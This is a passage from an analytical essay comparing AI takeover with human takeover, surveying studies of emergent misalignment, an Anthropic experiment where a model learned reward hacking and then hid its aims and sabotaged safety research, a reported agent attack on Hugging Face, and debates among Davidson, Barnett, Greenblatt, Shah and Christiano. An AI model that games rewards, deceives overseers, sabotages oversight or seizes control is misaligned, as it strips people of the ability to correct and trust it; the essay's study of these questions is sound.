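Offering the models outcomes they preferred did not reliably improve their work, even compared with offering nothing, though they could plainly do better when told to. So a model may consistently say that it would rather save more lives and still not try harder when lives are supposedly at stake. People also often fail to act on their stated values, but most would make some extra effort if a stranger's life depended on an essay.

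One less damning explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. Another is that they regard doing the task well as their job, whatever the prize. Harmful prizes did make their work worse. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful causes, so the preferences that affected their behaviour may have been ones that developers deliberately gave them.

Some unplanned preferences also affect what models do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models preferred tasks that called for what they would have written anyway, and avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. According to Wang and colleagues, the aims of training do not explain many of these preferences.

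This result gives mixed support to the argument from shared values. The preferences seem quite human, since most people dislike tedium and awkward conversations. But a doctor who avoids telling patients bad news is putting her own comfort ahead of their interests. Such preferences would add little to the overlap between a model's values and those of Carol, the impartial judge, who cares about the patients.

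### What happens when training goes wrong

In most of these tests, the models' training had more or less succeeded. The argument from shared values concerns an AI whose training failed, so training failures studied in the laboratory may be more relevant.

Carlsmith's example of a model trained to write faulty code comes from an experiment published in 2025 by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o further on examples of an assistant that slipped security flaws into code without telling the user. The examples did not discuss ethics or politics. Yet when asked about other subjects, the new model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, expressed admiration for leading Nazis, or gave advice that could have killed the person who followed it. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment* because bad training on a narrow task had made the model malicious much more broadly.

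Whether bad behaviour spread seemed to depend on the apparent intention behind the code. In one comparison, where the user in the examples asked for the flawed code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not make the model malicious. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion that the model had drawn a conclusion about its own character.

The malice was also uneven across questions, though broad, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The study found that a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the narrow training partly drew out tendencies that earlier training had left in the model.

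Anthropic reported a more natural example in late 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by making a test pass even though the program does not work. They then trained the model on programming tasks where it could cheat in this way. As it learned to cheat, it also began to hide its aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research meant to detect such behaviour, though the training rewarded none of these other behaviours.

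Ordinary safety training then improved its behaviour in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when working alone on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but it became much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. As with the security class, the same act had different effects depending on what it seemed to imply about the model's character.

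### Hostile, alien or indifferent

The models in these experiments behaved more like film villains than like the misaligned AI pessimists usually imagine, which wants something strange and is indifferent to people. The models talked about domination and deceived people, and one vice led to others in a way that would make sense in a human being.

This is some evidence against the view that, when training fails, an AI's goals will be random picks from a vast range of possible goals. A model that has learned about people from human text may fail in a human way, and its values may be closer to ours than a paperclip machine's. Closer values are not necessarily better, since Carol would prefer a galaxy of paperclips to one run by a sadist.

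Suppose that a misaligned AI has a 20% chance of being fairly kind, with a future worth 0.3 to Carol, and an 80% chance of being indifferent, with a future worth −0.02. Its average score is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (−0.02) = 0.044.

Now suppose that one percentage point of the 80 belongs to a malicious AI, whose future is worth −5. The average falls to

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.79 × (−0.02) + 0.01 × (−5) ≈ −0.006.

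These figures are invented, but they show why even a small chance of real malice can outweigh a much larger chance of kindness.

It is unclear whether the models in these experiments are really malicious. A model that produces text saying it wants to enslave humanity may be imitating a villain, with no plan or lasting desire to do so. Any doubt about whether a polite assistant's kindness is real applies equally to this apparent cruelty.

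The best-known incident outside such experiments suggests a different motive. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face that July seemed mainly to want to understand how they were being scored. This is closer to the indifference that pessimists expect. The agents may have had nothing against Hugging Face, but its interests did not stop them. One incident cannot establish what misaligned AIs are generally like, but it does show that the malicious behavior seen in experiments is not the only kind of failure to worry about.

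### How much good behaviour can tell us

The preferences a model displays may belong to the character it is playing, as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) points out. The paper describes a simple statistical tool trained to predict, from the internal activity of two models, which tasks they would choose. Such methods may eventually show whether a model has preferences that persist across characters. If it has none, its behaviour after a takeover would depend on which character was in control.

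Even without this problem, good behaviour is weak evidence when a model that does not care would behave just as well. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 30% chance that a model really cares about people. A caring model would pass some test of everyday kindness 95% of the time, and a model playing a role would pass it 90% of the time. If the model passes, she should raise her estimate to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

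A thousand similar conversations might not help much more, because the same trained role could explain all of them. But if a caring model would pass a harder test 90% of the time, and a model playing a role only 30% of the time, a pass would raise her estimate from 30% to 56%.

The AIs that take over may also not resemble the ones that people test. Suppose 90 out of every 100 advanced systems care about people and 10 do not. A researcher who tests one at random will probably find that it cares. But suppose a caring system has a 1% chance of taking over and an uncaring one has a 20% chance. For every 100 systems, the expected number of takeovers is then 0.9 by caring systems and 2 by uncaring ones, so uncaring systems would carry out about 70% of takeovers. Even if Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is right that current models are nicer than people, the AI that Anna has to compare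 with a human ruler may be one of the exceptions.

The evidence still has some value. If nearly all models trained on human text had some concern for others, a misaligned model might have some too, because it would share most of the same training. And if models never acquired such concern even when developers tried to instil it, finding it in a model whose training had failed would be surprising.

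The most useful experiments would therefore look for concern for others in models that are already misaligned. Researchers could test whether a model that had learned to cheat still avoided hurting bystanders when avoiding harm made cheating harder. If it did so in different roles and when nothing indicated that it was being watched, the case for substantial overlap with human values would be much stronger. The case would be stronger still if the model protected beings that its developers had never mentioned, even when this lowered its score, because that is harder to explain as a habit learned for the test.

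The estimate should fall if a model's concern disappears as soon as it lowers the model's score, or whenever someone gives the model a new role. It should also fall if more capable models hurt people more readily when people are in the way. The worst result would be a model that gives up part of its score to hurt someone, because indifference could not explain that.

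## The human and the AI that would actually take control

A human who takes over may not resemble the typical human, just as the AI that takes over may not resemble the typical AI. Most humans will never try to seize control of the world, and anyone who tries and succeeds will be unusual. The values of typical humans may therefore be a poor guide to how that person would treat others.

The relevant comparison is therefore between the human and the AI that would actually take control, rather than between the average human and the average AI. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, only an AI with certain properties would attempt takeover, and only if it saw a realistic chance of success. A human who seizes control must likewise be ambitious, capable and willing to break rules that hold other people back.

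This selection is weaker when nobody seizes control. If companies and governments slowly hand their decisions to AI systems, the systems in charge will resemble the ones that sell well. A human might also inherit control from a parent or a political party.

### Davidson's argument

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks whether it would be worse for an AI to take over the world or for a person or small group to use AI to do so. He presents the essay as a rough note.

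Davidson expects future AI systems, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. He finds current models kinder, more patient and more honest than people, and thinks training explains why. Natural selection favoured selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and selfishness still often pays within a person's lifetime. Developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch a model much more closely than a society can watch its citizens. Davidson accepts that developers might still reward very capable AIs for deceiving them.

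He then considers which AIs would seize power. People know roughly how much human values vary but far less about what values future AIs will have, so the range of possible AI values is wider. If only agents with bad values took over, this wider range would count against the AI, because its worst cases are further below its average than a human's are.

But Davidson thinks this picture is misleading, because whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its restraint, meaning its willingness to cooperate, obey the law and respect other people's freedom, and less on what it ultimately wants. An AI that wanted to cure every disease might seize power to do it faster if it had no respect for the law. So a takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but it would be only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good aims.

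Davidson expects a human usurper to be self-obsessed, manipulative and callous. Such a person might also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. In the human's favour, people with these traits often hurt others as a means to something else, and a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth has less reason to do so. Davidson also worries that a human ruler would make disastrous mistakes when handling threats from other powerful agents, though a ruler who took advice from AI could avoid these mistakes.

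Davidson's largest concession is that future training might produce AIs that use the galaxy for something almost worthless to humans. Developers are running out of internet text, and future AIs may learn mostly by completing tasks, such as software projects, that a program scores automatically. This would favour drives like making steady progress and avoiding anything the task does not require. Davidson thinks some training in kindness would remain, so these AIs might waste much of the future but still create a great deal of value. He suggests training AIs that write software in simulated companies, where they deal with colleagues and customers, and reviewers sometimes check their behaviour.

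He ends by leaning towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

### The selection effect in numbers

A small model with invented figures shows how much the comparison between humans and AIs depends on which kinds of agents tend to gain power. Each agent has a goodness score, which measures how good its values are by human standards. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores have a mean of 1, because Davidson expects AIs to be nicer, and a standard deviation of 3, because their values are harder to predict.

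Suppose first that only agents with scores below −1 seize power. This includes about 16% of humans and 25% of AIs. On average, the bottom 16% of a bell curve is 1.53 standard deviations below its mean, and the bottom 25% is 1.27 below. The average scores of those who seize power are therefore

humans: 0 − 1.53 × 1 ≈ −1.5

AIs: 1 − 1.27 × 3 ≈ −2.8.

The AIs are better on average, but the AI that takes over is worse than the human who does.

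Now suppose that power goes to the least restrained 16% of humans and 25% of AIs instead. Restraint has a correlation of 0.8 with goodness in humans and 0.3 in AIs. Someone's lack of restraint then lowers their expected goodness only in proportion to the correlation, so the averages become

humans: 0 − 0.8 × 1.53 × 1 ≈ −1.2

AIs: 1 − 0.3 × 1.27 × 3 ≈ −0.1.

The ranking reverses, although the bell curves and the fractions of humans and AIs that seize power are the same as before. The low correlation for AIs causes the reversal, as varying it while keeping the human correlation at 0.8 shows.

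| Correlation between restraint and goodness in AIs | AI that seizes power | Human who seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| 0.6 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| 0.9 | −2.4 | −1.2 |

The two rulers are equally good when the correlation is a little under 0.6. The human correlation matters less. If it were also 0.3, the human ruler's score would be about −0.5, still slightly worse than the AI's.

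One reason to expect a high correlation in humans is that the callousness that lets someone betray his allies also makes him indifferent to his subjects. In an AI, obedience and good aims may come from different parts of training, so one could fail without the other. However, an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research. If learning one bad behavior tends to lead to others, a correlation of 0.3 may be much too low.

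The result also depends on AIs being nicer on average to begin with. If their mean were 0 instead of 1, with the same fraction seizing power, the second calculation would give about −1.1 for the AI and −1.2 for the human, practically a tie. If their mean were −1, the AI would score −2.1, clearly worse than the human.

A goodness score also differs from the value of a future. The long lower tail of the AI curve may consist mostly of futures worth about 0 to Carol, like a galaxy of paperclips, while the lower tail of the human curve includes futures with negative value.

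### How nice the average AI would be

Davidson also posted the essay, as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI risk. After reading it, one reader thought a human takeover would probably be better, though with significant uncertainty. In several replies, readers challenged the claim that the average AI would be nice. One commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy but wrong if it turns out to be hard, and expected it to get harder as developers rely more on rewarding results. When asked, the commenter said this affected both the chance of a takeover and how bad it would be.

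Another commenter thought that nearly every AI capable of a takeover would already have bad values, since a clever AI would behave well in training whatever it wanted. A takeover would then give no new evidence about the AI's values. In the model, this view amounts to giving AIs a mean far below that of humans, in which case their restraint hardly matters.

Davidson doubts that AIs will want anything very alien, because he thinks humans and AIs divide the world into much the same concepts. A critic replied that AI systems have often learned goals quite different from the intended ones. Someone else pointed out that this shows an AI can learn the wrong goal, but not that the goal will be alien. The critic called this reasonable and accepted that researchers can usually describe the wrong goals of simple systems in human terms. For example, one system learned to identify rulers instead of tumours.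 The critic expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to describe, but admitted that this was only an intuition.

Another commenter noted that the average may also be the wrong figure for someone deciding whether to work on alignment. Their work makes a difference only if developers would otherwise narrowly fail, and an AI that was almost aligned is more likely than most misaligned AIs to have kept some human values.

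### How common dark traits are

Psychologists study several traits that would be dangerous in a ruler. *Psychopathy* combines a lack of empathy and guilt with antisocial behaviour, *narcissism* is an inflated sense of one's importance, *Machiavellianism* is a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends, and *sadism* is pleasure in other people's suffering. These traits tend to occur together, and people can have each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

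*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of people are psychopaths. The estimate was 1.2% on the strictest common measure, a checklist developed in prisons. That checklist gives weight to a criminal record, so it may miss careful psychopaths who have never been caught. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites studies that report rates as high as 21% in some groups, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the definition.

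Estimates for sadism are no firmer. According to *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023), about 7% of people in student samples report a mild form of it. The true figure may be higher, because few people like to admit they enjoy hurting others. Sadism is more closely linked to psychopathy than to the other dark traits.

How strongly power selects for these traits may matter more than how common they are. Suppose that psychopaths are ten times as likely as other people to seize control. If 4.5% of people are psychopaths, the chance that the usurper is one is

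(0.045 × 10) / (0.045 × 10 + 0.955) ≈ 0.32.

If only 1.2% of people are psychopaths, and they are ten times as likely as others to seize control, the chance that the person who takes control is a psychopath is about 11%. If they are a hundred times as likely, the chance is 55%.

Nobody has measured this ratio for world domination, but studies of people with more ordinary power suggest it is above one. Sanz-García and colleagues found higher rates of psychopathy in samples from organisations than in the general public. *What is malevolence* puts the rate at 12.9% among groups such as managers and executives. It also reports that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point measure of dark traits in general. However, the candidates rated themselves, and students are not representative of the public.

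Dark traits seem to increase people's desire for power more clearly than their ability to get it. Impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison, and narcissists can lose their allies once people see through them. The most dangerous candidate is callous but patient, and psychologists know the least about such people because they rarely meet them in prisons or clinics.

### Despots

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that leaders with extreme dark traits helped cause some of the worst catastrophes in history. It describes how Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, how Mao enjoyed watching it, and how Hitler had films made of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him. Many people who dealt with these leaders misjudged them. Truman, for example, left a meeting believing that Stalin would keep his agreements.

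Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that political chaos and extreme ideologies may matter more than personality. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less damage. They also list autocrats with relatively good policies, including Marcus Aurelius and Juan Carlos I of Spain.

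Most of these better rulers did not seize power. An emperor chose Marcus Aurelius as an heir, Franco chose Juan Carlos, and the Communist Party chose Gorbachev. Their record suggests that one person with great power can behave decently, but it is weak evidence about the kind of person who would take control of the world by force.

Davidson's hope that a secure ruler would become kinder is more plausible for some dark traits than others. A manipulative person without rivals has less need to manipulate anyone. A narcissist still wants admirers, though he may not care whether they are happy. A sadist values other people's suffering for its own sake, and wealth only makes it easier to cause.

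In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, people disagreed about how much of the universe a despot would harm. One suggested that power-hungry people care about what happens around them but seldom about other galaxies, so a despot might ruin his own region while most of the universe went fairly well. Another objected that a truly ruthless despot would send machines to store the energy of distant galaxies so that he could live as long as possible, rather than leave those galaxies to free people.

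Another commenter argued that almost no human wants humanity to die out, while many AI goals would lead to extinction. The reply was that no human has ever had the power to do without other people. Hitler needed his inner circle, but a future dictator could build machines that were better company and more obedient. Machines might not satisfy him, since much of what people want involves other people, whether it is being loved or being feared. Even so, Anna has little reason to prefer a ruler who keeps his subjects alive so that they can cower before him.

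A human tyranny might be easier to recover from than rule by a misaligned AI, because a human can die or change his mind. But a tyrant with a superintelligent adviser would surely ask it how to stay alive and in power.

### Whether power selects people or changes them

Althaus and Baumann note that where the rule of law is weak, people who are reluctant to betray and kill are at a serious disadvantage in violent politics. They also accept that power tends to corrupt, so some of a despot's cruelty may have developed after he took office.

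In an experiment that Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published in 2015, leaders divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could increase their own earnings by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. Those with more followers and more freedom of choice did this more often. Honest people behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

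Cruelty may also grow with practice. Lobbestael and colleagues describe a study in which participants believed they were grinding up live bugs. Those told to kill five at the start, instead of one, had more favourable changes in mood. Small sums of money and faked insect deaths are very different from ruling a planet, but both results suggest that a person might rule worse than his past conduct would indicate.

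If the only problem is that bad people are more likely to gain power, choosing a ruler by lottery would remove most of the danger. But if power also changes people, even a kind person chosen this way might become a tyrant. An AI might be less exposed to this second problem, because its makers could stop it from learning after training. However, an AI able to take over the world would probably keep learning, and nobody knows how decades of unchecked power would affect its values.

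### One ruler and many

The argument from shared values begins with a claim about *most* humans, so it gives little reassurance if a single person takes control. He may be one of the exceptions, and the way he gained power makes this more likely. Althaus and Baumann add that nobody would be left to restrain any sadistic impulses a permanent dictator had.

When control is spread widely, by contrast, most people's values affect the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people are caring and would produce a future worth 0.8 to Carol if they controlled everything. Another 68% are mostly selfish and would produce one worth 0.2, and 2% are cruel and would produce one worth −5. Suppose also that among people who seize power, only 10% are caring, 70% are selfish and 20% are cruel. Finally, assume that the value each group produces is proportional to the resources it controls.

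| Who is in control | Expected value for Carol |
|---|---|
| One person who seized power | −0.78 |
| One person chosen at random | 0.28 |
| Everyone, with equal shares and no bargaining | 0.28 |
| Everyone, with cruelty banned | 0.38 |
| Everyone, with cruelty banned and trade | 0.58 |

Sharing power equally is no better on average than choosing one person at random, but it is much less risky. The first gain comes from avoiding selection. The second comes from a ban on cruelty, which almost everyone in this example would support. Under the ban, the resources held by the cruel 2% are worth nothing to Carol, whereas without it their value to her would be very negative. In the last row, the selfish majority also lets caring people use half of its resources in return for comforts closer to home that take few resources to provide.

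Carol scored the indifferent AI's future at −0.02, and the future under the person who seized power does much worse. If 10% of usurpers still cared about others and the rest were selfish or cruel, she would prefer the AI unless fewer than about one in 20 were cruel. Broad human control does much better than that AI, even without trade. Value overlap therefore supports preferring humanity as a whole far more than it supports preferring any human who might seize the world.

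Bargaining also protects minority values. If Anna loves wilderness and most people do not, she and others like her can still bargain for some to be set aside, whereas a dictator who dislikes wilderness may leave none. An AI takeover may resemble the dictatorship even if millions of AIs take part, because they may all be copies of one model with the same values and so have nothing to bargain over.

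Broad control also has weaknesses. It does little for animals or digital minds that have no vote, unless enough voters care about them. Bargaining can also reward threats, and Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be more willing to make them. If the cruel 2% could demand a tenth of the galaxy in return for not torturing anyone, much of the gain from trade might go to them. The ban would need to be strong enough that nobody had to give in to their demands.

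Many possible takeovers would give power to more than one person but not to everyone. A national government that controlled AI might have to answer to millions of citizens, or to nobody once it no longer needed their labour. A coup by a hundred people would not guarantee a hundred independent sets of values, because the leader would probably choose the others for their loyalty.

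## Whether an impartial judge should prefer human successors

Carol, the impartial judge, gives a being's welfare the same weight whether it is a human, a hen or a machine. So far she has scored an indifferent AI's future at about 0, assuming that hardly anyone in it would have a life worth living. Barnett thinks people make this assumption too quickly. If the AIs themselves lived well, a galaxy full of them might be worth as much to Carol as one full of humans. Anyone who still preferred the humans might just be loyal to their own species.

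### Barnett's case for neutrality

In a 2024 essay, Barnett addressed his argument to *total utilitarians*, who want the universe to contain as much welfare as possible and do not mind whose it is. Some of them think welfare consists of good experiences, and others think it consists of getting what one wants. On either view, whether an AI wants the same things as humans makes no direct difference. An AI getting something odd that it wants is as good as a human getting something ordinary that they want.

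An AI's values could still matter indirectly. Aligned AIs might be more likely than misaligned ones to be conscious, or to fill the universe with happy beings because some humans want them to. Barnett finds neither claim convincing.

Developers would train aligned and misaligned AIs in much the same way, so Barnett sees little reason why only the aligned ones would be conscious. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. An odd goal would not rule out consciousness either. A man can take pleasure in buying a luxury watch, and Barnett imagines a civilisation of AIs that take the same pleasure in making paperclips.

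He then points out that few humans are trying to fill the universe with happy beings. Birth rates are falling, and when people breed conscious animals in large numbers, it is usually for food. Most people would also rather keep a forest wild than replace it with data centres full of happy digital minds, which a total utilitarian might prefer. Since people spend most of their resources on themselves and their families, putting humans in control is very different from putting utilitarians in control.

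A misaligned AI will have learned from human text, so Barnett expects its values to draw on human moral concepts even if they do not match human values. It might learn the idea that good experiences matter without the human attachment to wild forests, and so end up more utilitarian than humans, which he thinks would not be hard.

Barnett concludes that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer human control. Utilitarians often treat extinction as the worst possible outcome, but he thinks they are imagining something like an asteroid, which would leave the universe empty. An AI that killed everyone would probably leave a civilisation of its own. He still supports work on alignment, mainly because he cares about people alive now.

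### Value on purpose and value by accident

Greenblatt replied that nearly all the future's value will come from agents who are trying to create it, which is in line with the premise about control. For example, a computer running the happiest possible minds might create vastly more welfare than the same computer running minds that design microchips, even if the designers enjoy their work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that it creates 1,000 times as much. If humans devote 1% of their resources to happy lives and the rest to the ordinary economy, the value of their future is

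0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99,

and the 1% supplies about nine tenths of it. An AI civilisation whose members enjoy their work just as much, but which devotes nothing to happy lives, scores 1. If it devotes 0.2%, it scores about 3. If it devotes 2%, it scores about 21 and beats the humans. So a small difference in how many agents want to create good lives can matter far more than whether ordinary workers are conscious.

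Barnett objected that consumption can also be deliberate. An AI that gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much to total welfare as one that gives the same experience to someone else, so he does not see why altruism should count for so much more than selfishness. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents are too few. There are about ten billion humans, and however blissful they became, they would need very little of a galaxy's computing power. Only someone who wants more happy beings to exist has a reason to use the rest to create happiness.

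Barnett then argued that the small number of humans favours the AIs, because human control might produce a small, rich population and AI control a huge, poorer one with more total welfare. Greenblatt thinks that both totals would be negligible compared with what deliberate effort could achieve. He also doubts that AIs trained by current methods would care about their own experiences, since he expects them to want particular outcomes in the world instead.

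Greenblatt's reply seems right for anyone who thinks, as total utilitarians do, that value grows in proportion to resources. But it does not by itself give a reason to prefer humans, because humans and misaligned AIs could both be mostly selfish. The answer would then depend on which group included more agents like Carol.

### Who is more likely to share Carol's aims

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks the answer is fairly clear, because we know that some humans are utilitarians and do not know that any AIs will be. He illustrated this with a simple model. Imagine that a million value systems are compatible with human moral concepts, that humans hold 1,000 of them, and that his own is among the 1,000. If humans divide the future equally between their value systems, his gets a thousandth of it. If an AI instead has 1,000 value systems picked at random from the million, there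 is only a one in a thousand chance that his is among them. His expected share is therefore

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The model assumes that utilitarianism is no easier to arrive at than any other value system. Barnett denies this, comparing utilitarianism to building pyramids. A pyramid is so simple that many civilisations would probably think of it, and "create lots of good experiences" is a similarly simple aim.

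Shah replied by asking why any humans are utilitarians. He thinks it has a lot to do with the fact that they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy for others. If so, an AI that lacks these traits is less likely to become a utilitarian, however simple the view is. In response to Barnett's point about human intuitions, he noted that an AI might well lack the human attachment to wild forests, but it might equally lack the human belief that suffering is bad, in which case it would not be a utilitarian.

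Barnett made the good point that the model itself, like Hanson's argument about changing values, applies to our grandchildren as well as to AIs, since hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. Shah accepted this as a reason for some concern, but he expects to have more in common with future humans than with AIs because he shares more of their background.

Barnett also argued that developers are under strong pressure to make AIs kind, perhaps kinder than any human. Shah pointed out that if this pressure made an AI kind, its alignment would have largely succeeded, but the argument from shared values is about AIs whose training has failed. If such an AI has also taken over, its developers failed even to teach it not to take over. Barnett's essay gives reasons why such an AI *might* have values that Carol likes, but few reasons to expect that it would.

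### Greenblatt's estimates

In a separate exchange, Greenblatt listed his reasons for preferring human control, roughly in order of importance. Barnett questioned nearly all of them.

| Greenblatt's reason | Barnett's answer |
|---|---|
| An AI may have learned only to do well in training, which could leave it with bizarre values | People also behave well partly because others tell them to |
| Companies will train AIs for narrow commercial purposes | Natural selection shaped humans for something just as far from utilitarianism |
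| Other humans would probably reach conclusions like his after long reflection | Why would the same reasons not apply to AIs? |
| AIs have no genetic bottleneck, so training can give them very specific drives | Interesting, but he had not thought about it much |
| AIs may train alongside very similar minds, and so care less about variety | This seems weak |

The disagreement about reflection is the most important, since Greenblatt's case depends on humans eventually agreeing with him. He argued that utilitarianism is a natural extension of feelings that evolution gave people. In his account, people start by caring about themselves, their relatives and their tribe, and some then notice that the boundary is arbitrary. Barnett thought that an AI trained to satisfy customers started closer to utilitarianism than that, and said that GPT-4 already seemed more interested in making others happy than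 most people are.

He also asked why being human should be the relevant similarity. Greenblatt is human, but he is also intelligent and learned from 21st-century culture. AIs will share both of those traits, while people from the 12th century lack the second. Greenblatt replied that other humans' brains and upbringings are far more similar to his than any likely AI's. This is plausible, though neither showed which similarities make two minds agree after reflection.

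Greenblatt estimated that human control would be about four times as good as AI control, and that control by himself would be about three times as good as human control. If his own control is worth 1, the implied values are

own control: 1

human control: 1/3 ≈ 0.33

AI control: 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 ≈ 0.08.

On this scale, he loses 0.67 if humanity takes control in his place, and another 0.25 if an AI then takes control from humanity. Most of the possible loss therefore comes from control passing to other humans. But the human future is still four times as good as the AI's. If an empty universe is worth 0, he should consider AI control only as good as a 25% chance of human control and a 75% chance of an empty universe.

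These figures are far from the view that small errors in values destroy everything, and he said he rejects the extreme fragility he associates with Yudkowsky's research institute. In the earlier model, each step away from one's values preserves a fraction r of the remaining value. His figures would fit that model if r were a third, other humans were one step away, and AIs were only about 2.3 steps away.

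Greenblatt admitted that his list of reasons was not very strong and that his views were messy. Elsewhere he guessed that, under human control, more than half of the resources beyond our galaxy would go to whatever people favoured after careful and altruistic reflection. If the true share is far smaller, human control loses much of its advantage. Another participant in that discussion thought a misaligned AI's future was probably worse than nothing, because it might contain a lot of suffering. Greenblatt suspected that, for the same amount of computing, the worst experiences might be five times as bad as the best are good, but he saw no strong reason why an AI would aim for them.

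Barnett's own numbers are surprisingly close to Greenblatt's. He once put misaligned AIs built tomorrow at 15% of the value of aligned AIs built tomorrow, which is lower than Greenblatt's quarter. But he was speaking for himself and not for a total utilitarian, and he gives a lot of weight to people alive today and their relationships. (He put aligned AIs built in a hundred years at only 50%, since many of those things would be gone.)

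### Whether it is parochial to care what successors want

Some prominent people in AI think preferring humans is a prejudice. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward. Sutton asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, given that humans had replaced other species. The quoted piece also cites a report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a speciesist for objecting to the idea that the best kind of intelligence should win.

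Soares had answered this charge in his 2023 essay on cosmopolitan values. *Cosmopolitanism* here means caring about all minds, however strange, and wanting them to flourish in their own way. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome a future full of strange minds. But he doesn't expect most AIs to want one, because welcoming strange minds is itself a value that most possible goals don't include.

He tells a story in which humans meet the drones of an alien ant queen. The drones explain that they would like to kill the humans, take their resources and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they will have to trade instead. This baffles the humans, who know the queen is sentient and had assumed that all sentient beings respect one another. The drones reply that such respect is peculiar to humans. The humans would be happy for the queen to get what she wants, but this does not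 make her wish them well.

A person can value all minds and still refuse to give power to one that values only its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a cosmic paradox of tolerance. Someone who wants the universe to contain many kinds of civilisation should not let one that wants only titanium cubes reach all the stars first.

Barnett could accept this and still say, correctly, that the queen's satisfaction counts. But a galaxy might contain only one queen, and her satisfaction is little value to get from a hundred billion stars. In another of Soares's stories, an AI fills the universe with puppet shows and dismantles itself to provide material for more puppets. The shows are very complex and no two are alike, but nobody is left to watch them. The story illustrates how an AI with complicated goals might create nothing valuable.

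Soares says his essay states his position without arguing for it. The essay answers the charge of parochialism, since Carol can reject the ant queen without caring about anyone's species. But it does not show that training on human text would produce a mind like the ant queen's, and Barnett thinks such training probably would not.

### Children, companies and aliens

Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspected in 2018 that these people were thinking of AIs as children, and said it would be just as accurate to think of them as companies. One can imagine AIs spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art, as artificial children might, or maximising their own strange kind of profit, as an automated PepsiCo might.

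He argued that neither comparison tells us much, and that the first makes people hopeful without giving them a reason. He also worried that companies will learn to build AIs that seem lovable. A machine with the goals of PepsiCo might be better than humans at appearing human, and then anyone who questioned its goals would look like a monster.

Yet Christiano rejects the opposite view, that no misaligned AI could be a good successor. He is drawn to the golden rule, and he would feel bad if the people of Earth harmed the people of another star for their own advantage. If aligning AI turns out to be very hard, our relationship with a misaligned AI might be a bit like the one with those aliens. We would hold all the power only because we arrived first, and a good neighbour might let the AI have the universe rather than run a large risk that nobody gets it.

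His deliberately strange example is a civilisation that cannot align AI, so it simulates a planet until intelligent life evolves there, then hands over the real world to the people in the simulation. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world and gain another, and none would run a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations would exploit the arrangement by accepting a world and never giving one up, so the simulators would have to test their candidates and release only those that would do the same for others.

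Commenters doubted that anyone could predict what aliens would do without simulating them in enormous detail. Christiano called the scheme implausible as a way of building AI. He used it to argue that at least some AIs outside human control would be good successors, and that people should try to find out which.

The golden rule is a weaker reason to favour the AI that companies are likely to build. Christiano said he would find the golden rule argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as us, because we could then expect it to treat us as well as we treated it. A system trained to complete tasks and win customers does not come from that range. If it would never have given up anything for us, the golden rule gives us a reason to treat it decently, but not to give it control of the galaxy.

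Christiano said that, if forced to guess, he would expect the AI's own flourishing to recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. He thought more work on the question could move this figure to 0% or above 90%. Greenblatt's ratio of four to one is similar, but Greenblatt had read Christiano's essay and agreed with almost all of it, so the two estimates are not independent.

### Keeping the choice open

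Christiano would rather keep humans in control even if a misaligned AI would probably be a good successor, because humans could think for longer and still hand over the universe later. A misaligned AI that had control would be unlikely to give it back. This is an argument from *option value*, the benefit of being able to decide after learning more.

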